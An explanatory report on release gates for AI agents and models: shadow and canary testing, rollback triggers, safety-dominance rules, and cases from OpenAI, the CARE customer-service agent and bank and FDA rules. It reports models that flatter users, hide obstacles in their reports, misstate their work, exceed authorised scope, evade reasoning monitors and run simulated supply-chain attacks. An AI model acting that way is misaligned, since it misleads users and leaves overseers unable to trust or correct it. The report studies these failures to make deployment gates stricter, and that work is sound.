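The length of a silent trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how long it takes to appear, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. Even a large sample of requests can miss rare but important kinds. A shop that gets 100,000 requests a month and sees one hijacked account per 20,000 requests will see about five a month. If it copies a random 10% of traffic to the challenger, the challenger will receive none of these cases in about 61% of months. Copying every request that follows a change of email address or bank card, plus 10% of the rest, would catch most of them with little extra traffic.

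The length of a shadow run also matters, because a longer run can reveal changes over time that a short one would miss, even with the same number of inputs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent deployment at a children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions over six months, with results for each month. A busy web service handles that many requests in minutes.

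A developer can define the end of the shadow run by a list of required cases instead of a date. For the refund agent, the list might include every tool and language, one month-end, at least one outage at the courier, and 300 fraud attempts. If live traffic does not produce one of these cases in a reasonable time, the team can construct it. The orthopaedic guide requires documented stress tests with unusual images, such as scans distorted by metal, before a system moves beyond shadow mode.

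Labels may arrive long after the decisions. If customers have six weeks to dispute a refund, the developer has to wait six weeks after the last case before counting the results, and a worse version may stay in service in the meantime.

### What a canary release adds

A canary release supplies the missing outcomes, because the bank accepts or rejects the challenger's payments and customers reply to its messages. The developer should randomly assign each customer to a version and keep them on it throughout a conversation. Otherwise, nobody can tell which version caused the outcome.

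A shop can first let staff approve each of the challenger's actions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this arrangement human-in-the-loop and lists what it reveals, including edits, overrides and the extra workload. Customers see the challenger's replies, but a person must approve any payment before it goes through. The results reflect the challenger and the reviewer together, so they may look better than the challenger's results would on its own.

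Once the challenger acts alone, the shop can learn about harm only after some has occurred. Suppose the champion makes false commits in 1% of cases and the challenger in 2.5%, as in the first refund agent example. If the shop knows the champion's rate well and stops the canary at nine false commits within the first 450 cases, it will catch this challenger about 79% of the time. In 450 cases, the challenger makes about 11 false commits on average, roughly seven more than the champion would.

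The share of traffic hardly changes how many customers encounter a fault before it is detected, because detection depends on the number of cases. With 100,000 monthly requests, collecting 450 cases takes about two weeks at a 1% share and less than three days at 5%. A small share helps most against sudden, obvious faults, since fewer customers encounter them in the hour before someone notices. It also gives reviewers time to label cases before many more arrive.

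Testing the rate of safe completions requires a larger canary. If the challenger is just as good as the champion, the shop needs about 2,300 cases to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than 2 percentage points from 82%. In the meantime, it can limit the damage by restricting the size of the challenger's actions, as EDGAR does in autonomous mode. A £50 cap on each refund keeps even a gravely mistaken payment small. The canary then provides no evidence about larger refunds, so the shop should raise the cap in stages rather than remove it when it promotes the challenger.

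### Rollback triggers

The developer should fix the conditions for rollback in advance, just like the promotion rule. These thresholds are invented:

| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Grave error | One disclosure of another customer's data, or one payment above the cap | Stop the canary immediately |
| Too many false commits | Nine within the first 450 cases | Roll back |
| Technical fault | Error rate twice the champion's over the same hour | Roll back automatically |
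| Missing input | Delivery records unavailable | Hand requests to staff |

Staff can check the count of false commits after every case without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the count can only go up. A challenger exactly as safe as the champion would reach nine false commits within 450 cases about 4% of the time. The last trigger leads to a handover because the champion would also lack the delivery records. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, likewise recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance leaves predefined limits.

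Automatic triggers work best for faults that a computer can measure directly. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a platform that rolls back to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed their limits. A wrong refund would not trigger this rollback, and Uber acknowledges that agents also need monitoring for behaviour such as policy compliance.

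In 2025, shadow testing covered more than 75% of Uber's critical online uses of machine learning. The fully automated form focuses on shifts in the model's predictions, and teams can also get credit for their own experiments that measure business results such as conversion rates. A use can therefore count as covered without a test showing that the challenger was safe, which is why a developer should look at what a safeguard measures.

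### Why rollback cannot undo a commit

Rollback cannot recover a refund, recall an email or make someone forget an address that the agent disclosed. The damage depends on how quickly the shop notices. At 5% of traffic, a challenger with a false-commit rate of 2.5% makes about four wrong actions a day. If reviewers need three days to label cases, it will have made about 12 before the first day's errors are fully counted, or about 250 at full traffic.

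Holding the challenger's payments for a day before releasing them gives reviewers time to cancel the wrong ones. Once a payment has gone out, the shop can only try to correct it, for example by asking for the money back, which may fail or cause a new dispute. However, the hold makes customers wait longer for their money, and it can't undo a disclosure that a customer has already read.

The challenger can also leave traces that affect the champion after rollback. If it wrote "customer verified" in a fraudster's notes, the champion may rely on that note. If it promised a refund, the customer will expect the champion to pay it. The developer therefore needs to tag everything the challenger writes so that staff can find and review its notes and open promises. Even in the simulated robot experiment, which had no customers, rollback failed to restore safe operation in about a fifth of attempts.

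Returning users to the old version is harder once they have adapted to the new one. Screven and colleagues note that insulin users tune their settings over weeks and months in response to the algorithm. If the developer then withdraws an update, users are left running the old software with settings tuned for the new version, which is the reverse of the mismatch that made the update risky.

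## Release decisions and update rules on record

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in a live test on a small group of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

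The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's review before the release had four parts:

| Part of the review | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
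| Expert testing | How the model behaves in long hands-on use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of the four measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process. The company had discussed the risk internally but had not asked its testers to look for it. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions. It chose the numbers and later called that the wrong decision.

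The sycophancy came partly from training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and its early assessment was that together they caused the problem. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also measured thumbs-up ratings, so users' preference for agreeable replies could influence both the training and the test meant to check it.

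### A rule protects only what it measures

A safety-dominance rule would probably also have approved the update, given the measures OpenAI had at the time. Users seemed at least as satisfied, and the safety evaluations showed no new harm. A larger A/B test would only have shown more precisely that people liked the model. The rule could have rejected the update only if it had included a count of the harm in question, such as how often the model endorsed users' reckless plans.

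A developer can't list every harm in advance, but an expert's objection can prompt a new measurement. Suppose a tester complains that a challenger agrees with everything. The team writes 200 conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea, and runs both versions on them. If the champion endorses 10 of the ideas and the challenger endorses 30, the team has a measured result to use at the gate. If both endorse 10, the team has some evidence that the tester was reacting to a change in tone. OpenAI's testers were in fact more concerned about tone and style than about excessive agreement.

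The withdrawal took longer than a typical software rollback. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Some of them had already followed the model's advice, and restoring the old version could not undo that.

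OpenAI promised these changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
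- It would broaden its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise changes the most because it allows OpenAI to block a release over a harm that nobody can yet measure well. Its usefulness depends on how often the testers are right, and OpenAI does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all good updates, an automatic veto would block that half, whereas a short pause to build a test would only delay it.

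### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been released earlier that month and was in service. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests, and in some cases did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

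Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the new model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Jain said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling the user accurately what work it had done, but the coverage does not name the evaluations or give scores.

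Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up less often will finish more work, but it will also carry on in more cases where it should have asked. Challenger A in the four-version example showed the same pattern.

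The decision is consistent with the dominance rule, but it doesn't show that OpenAI follows that rule. Jain spoke of a trade-off and of a bar that the model "didn't quite meet", which suggests that OpenAI judges how much worse a new model can be and still be released.

Even tests of whether a model stays within its scope can rank the same two models differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised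 supply-chain attacks in simulation. In such an attack, the agent tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra would pass a dominance rule based on OpenAI's test and fail one based on the institute's.

### The version that replaced it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after scrapping 6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The same day, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests. The blogger thezvi quotes the system card's main comparisons with GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

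On most alignment evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI also saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions, and adjusted what the models refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

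A strict rule covering any of these measures would have blocked the release unless a repair had returned the result to its old level. Misleading reports were also one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been smaller in 6.2 or of a less serious kind, since omitting an obstacle is different from lying about an action. Without scores for 6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much regression the company was willing to accept.

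GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, which weakens the finding that the two behave about equally well.

Developers who build on the model can use prompts to adjust its balance between persistence and caution. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's suggested prompts tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before any irreversible or destructive action. A shop that switches its refund agent to the new model would need to test it with the prompt it will use in deployment, because the prompt could shift the model toward handing over more cases or making more false commits.

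### Capability thresholds and reported regressions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, uses absolute thresholds. It rates a model High or Critical based on what the model could do in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in improving AI systems. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, judged that none reached High in improving AI systems, and added safeguards matched to each model's abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

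Safety dominance is a separate requirement that a new model behave at least as well as the old one. The thresholds concern how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands or without control, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A refund agent could stay far below every threshold while its false-commit rate doubled. A model could also cross a threshold because it became much better at finding software flaws, yet make fewer unauthorised changes than its predecessor.

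Thresholds also don't show further change once a model has passed the highest one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both count as Critical in cybersecurity, and thezvi points out that the framework has no higher level. Yet thezvi reads the tests as showing a moderate increase in ability between the two.

The system cards compare new models with old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on obeying restrictions, deceiving users, and behaviour in realistic work, and it uses Deployment Simulation to forecast misbehaviour in coding tasks. Several of these tests come close to counting false commits. The card's chapter on "safe completions" differs more from this report's measure of the same name, since it includes evaluations of how the model responds to challenging prompts.

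The cards also report results that got worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. Some of the errors came from the grader, but the rest seemed to be a real regression in some cases involving illicit activity, which OpenAI planned to investigate for future updates. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder for overseers to detect from what it writes and does.

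| Model | Worse than its predecessor on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) | Resistance to jailbreaks | Released, with the cause left for later investigation |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Monitorability | Released, with wider monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Two unnamed safety evaluations | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Reporting obstacles, resistance to jailbreaks, evasion of monitors | Released, with adjusted refusals |

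OpenAI released three of these four models despite the regressions, so a worse result does not automatically block a release there. No laboratory appears to publish a full safety-dominance rule, which would set separate conditions on useful work and harmful actions and automatically block a release if either got worse.

A laboratory has a good statistical reason not to block a release on every measure. With 30 independent comparisons and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, an equally safe model would look worse on at least one 79% of the time. The laboratory could still name a few harms in advance, such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work, and set a margin for each.

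Without such a rule, losses can build up from one release to the next. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra then evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a fixed reference would show the combined change. These losses matter because OpenAI describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection against misaligned behaviour, which becomes less reliable as models become harder to monitor.

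Comparing against a fixed reference isn't enough either. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant but was worse than the model it replaced, so it would have passed if compared only with the October version.

### A delivery company's gate for customer service

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a working gate for an agent much like the refund agent in the earlier examples. Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, uses the agent for complaints, refunds, compensation and cancellations in seven regions. GPT-5.4 originally did this work. The company wanted to replace it with a smaller model of its own, CARE-31B, which learns from its own failures in repeated rounds of training. A new version goes through four stages:

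1. It handles the cases of a fixed simulation test.
2. Inspectors examine the conversations from the test for faults that the simulation's pass mark ignores.
3. It serves part of the live traffic while GPT-5.4 serves the rest.
4. A person approves or rejects the promotion.

The company compiles the simulation test from its current rules and then freezes it, so every version starts from the same conditions. All versions in the study ran on 559 cases. Each case contains a simulated customer, an order database and a rule for judging the result, and each participant sees only its own part. In one kind of case, the database lists an order as delivered but the customer has not received it. The customer learns of the delivery record, and disputes it, only if the agent mentions it or an on-screen message shows it. An agent that never looks up the order doesn't reach the dispute, and the judge can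 fail it for asserting a status it never checked.

This design avoids much of the problem with recorded conversations, because the customer and the database respond to whatever the new version does. A run passes only if the agent took the required steps, did nothing the rules forbid, and left the order in the right state. The judge uses the outcome in the database rather than the agent's description of it, so an agent can't pass just by claiming to have issued a refund. The share of passes, which Jiang and colleagues call simulation accuracy, is close to a safe-completion rate.

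The inspectors then look for what the company calls Bad Cases. These include wrong decisions along the way, breaches of policy in replies, and poor language or service. The gate combines the two results into one score:

combined score = ½ × [simulation accuracy + (100 − Bad Case rate)]

A new version has to score at least as high as the deployed one. Jiang and colleagues give no numerical pass mark for the live comparison, whose main measure is the share of customers who rate the conversation four or five stars.

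### CARE's results under the dominance rule

The table's last column shows the result of applying the dominance rule to the two offline measures, comparing each version with the one before it. The difference in satisfaction is in percentage points, and all other figures except the combined score are percentages.

| Version | Simulation accuracy | Bad Case rate | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | Dominance over previous version |
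|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 | – |
| V1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 | passes |
| V2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 | fails |
| V3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 | passes |
| V4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 | fails |
| V5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 | fails |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – | – |

The combined score rises with every update, but three of the five would fail the dominance rule. V4 fails by less than one case out of 559, far too small a difference to be meaningful. V5 passes about 6 fewer cases than V4 but has about 12 fewer Bad Cases. Jiang and colleagues chose a single score so that a larger gain on one measure can outweigh a small loss on the other.

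The score weights a Bad Case and a failed simulation equally. V2 gained 1.46 points of accuracy and lost 0.37 points on Bad Cases, so a company that considers a Bad Case more than about four times as serious as a failed simulation should have rejected it (1.46 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 3.9). V5 is an improvement for anyone who considers a Bad Case at least half as serious as a failed simulation.

The published figures can't show whether false commits rose in any of these updates, because a failed simulation may be a forbidden refund or a needless handover, and a Bad Case may be a wrong action or a clumsy sentence. A forbidden refund might lower the score in both halves, and a needless handover in only one. Jiang and colleagues also state a stricter goal for replacing GPT-5.4, which is to reduce cost without lowering quality by more than a set tolerance or raising the rate of hard violations such as prohibited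 actions. This goal is close to safety dominance with a tolerance, and it applies separately to each set of business rules and tools. But it is a goal for the whole project, and the gate for each update uses the combined score. When they assess V5 against the goal, they compare Bad Case rates instead of hard violations.

V5 passes about 15 fewer simulated cases than GPT-5.4 but also has about 15 fewer Bad Cases, so their combined scores are almost equal. Under the dominance rule, V5 could not replace GPT-5.4. The company had a strong reason to want the replacement, since serving all customers with V5 lowered the cost per service order by 70.5%. That figure excludes some expenses, such as research and additional staff.

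One failed experiment shows why a gate needs both the Bad Case rate and the simulation pass rate. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of V4 with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one given reply over another. The resulting model handed customers to a human in its first turn. Its Bad Case rate was 1.88%, lower than V5's, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulations.

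V5's score may be slightly too high because the company chose V5 from four training configurations after evaluating them all on the same test. The closest competitor had the same simulation accuracy and 14 Bad Cases to V5's 11, and Jiang and colleagues advise against treating that gap as a real difference. They report no confidence intervals for the offline measures and have not yet measured how closely the simulator matches real customers.

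The live results did not always follow the offline ones. V1 improved on both offline measures but trailed GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction by more than V0 had. This may be noise, because the early periods had few ratings. V5's lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be chance (p = 0.47), and Jiang and colleagues claim only parity. Four successive versions served real customers while scoring below GPT-5.4 on satisfaction, partly because the training method depends on the mistakes each version makes in service.

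Satisfaction ratings are also a poor measure of false commits. The company inspects live conversations around the clock, but uses the results to find training material, not to compare versions.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler check for another deployed customer-service system. The developers replay past conversations to find which component failed, repair it, and test the repair on conversations they had held back. On 200 such sessions, the original system answered 173 correctly. A better ranking of help articles raised this to 177, and a separately tested change to the model that makes the final decision raised it to 181. After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of the new system's sessions accurate, compared with 79.00% for the older workflow. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have fully evaluated the system's actions, so harmful actions could have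 increased even though accuracy improved.

### Bank models and medical devices

Regulators in two fields have written down what an organisation should do before it replaces a model. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). It covered models that banks use to make estimates, such as how many borrowers will default.

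The guidance recommended a "parallel outcomes analysis" whenever a bank adjusted a model, comparing both the original and the adjusted model's forecasts with what actually happened. For example, if the original forecast a 3.0% default rate, the adjusted model forecast 2.5%, and the actual rate was 2.8%, the original was off by 0.2 percentage points and the adjusted model by 0.3. If the adjusted model did not outperform the original, the guidance told banks to expect that it would need further changes, or even a complete redesign, before replacing the original.

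This method is stricter than safety dominance because a tie is not enough, but weaker because it compares forecast accuracy with no separate condition on harm. An adjusted model could forecast total defaults better while underestimating losses among the riskiest borrowers. The method also needs outcomes that don't depend on which model is deployed. A bank can compare two forecasts for a loan it has made, but it has no outcome for an applicant it rejected using the old model.

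The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with updates in advance. Congress gave it the power to authorise predetermined change control plans in 2022, and in December 2024 it finalised guidance on such plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each. The plan has three parts:

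- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the criteria that the update must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and compares the modified device with the unmodified one.

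A plan for a model that detects obstructed kidneys, for instance, might allow yearly retraining on new images. The manufacturer might commit to release a retrained version only if it detects at least as many obstructed kidneys as the original and raises no more false alarms on a test set reserved for the purpose. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release an update that misses these criteria. A change the plan doesn't cover, such as using the model on adults, would generally need a new application.

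These criteria would amount to a dominance rule, but the FDA does not impose that rule on every manufacturer. The manufacturer proposes the criteria, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough for that device. The FDA does require the manufacturer to fix the tests and pass marks before it knows the results, as a promotion gate also requires. The comparison with the unmodified device also guards against a gradual decline over many small updates. A protocol could require evidence like the parallel run of the two insulin programs.

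Neither regime would work for a language-model agent without changes. A plan has to describe its modifications in advance, but a developer who replaces the underlying model may not know which behaviours will change. A shop could still borrow the structure. At the start of the year, it could decide which kinds of update may go through the ordinary gate and send all others, such as a higher refund limit, to a fuller review.

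### Why companies' own accounts are weak evidence

OpenAI published its account of GPT-4o after millions of people had used the faulty version. Outsiders rarely hear about a challenger that a company quietly rejected or a harmful update that nobody noticed, so published cases can't show how often gates work. A laboratory that reports stopping one release and withdrawing another may have tested five or fifty candidates that year.

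The reasons for a decision are also hard to establish from outside. Coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra relies heavily on the Journal's interview with Jain, although *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also cites a New York Times report. The decision came days after OpenAI had paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and during months of scrutiny over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. The test results may have been the only reason, or OpenAI might have accepted the same results at a time of less scrutiny.

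Outside testers sometimes get different results from the developer. OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress in biological capabilities between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. The UK institute's finding about supply-chain attacks differs from OpenAI's own test of scope in the same way. The evaluators used different tests, so both sides could be right, but OpenAI's figures alone give a more reassuring picture in both cases.

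CARE's figures come from the company that built the model, ran the tests and saves money if the model passes. Jiang and colleagues disclose many weaknesses, including a Bad Case rate that misses any fault the inspectors don't find. But outsiders can't rerun the 559 cases or read the conversations. They could check much more if companies published the number of cases behind each decision, the number of gains and losses between the two versions, and the rule the company had set beforehand.
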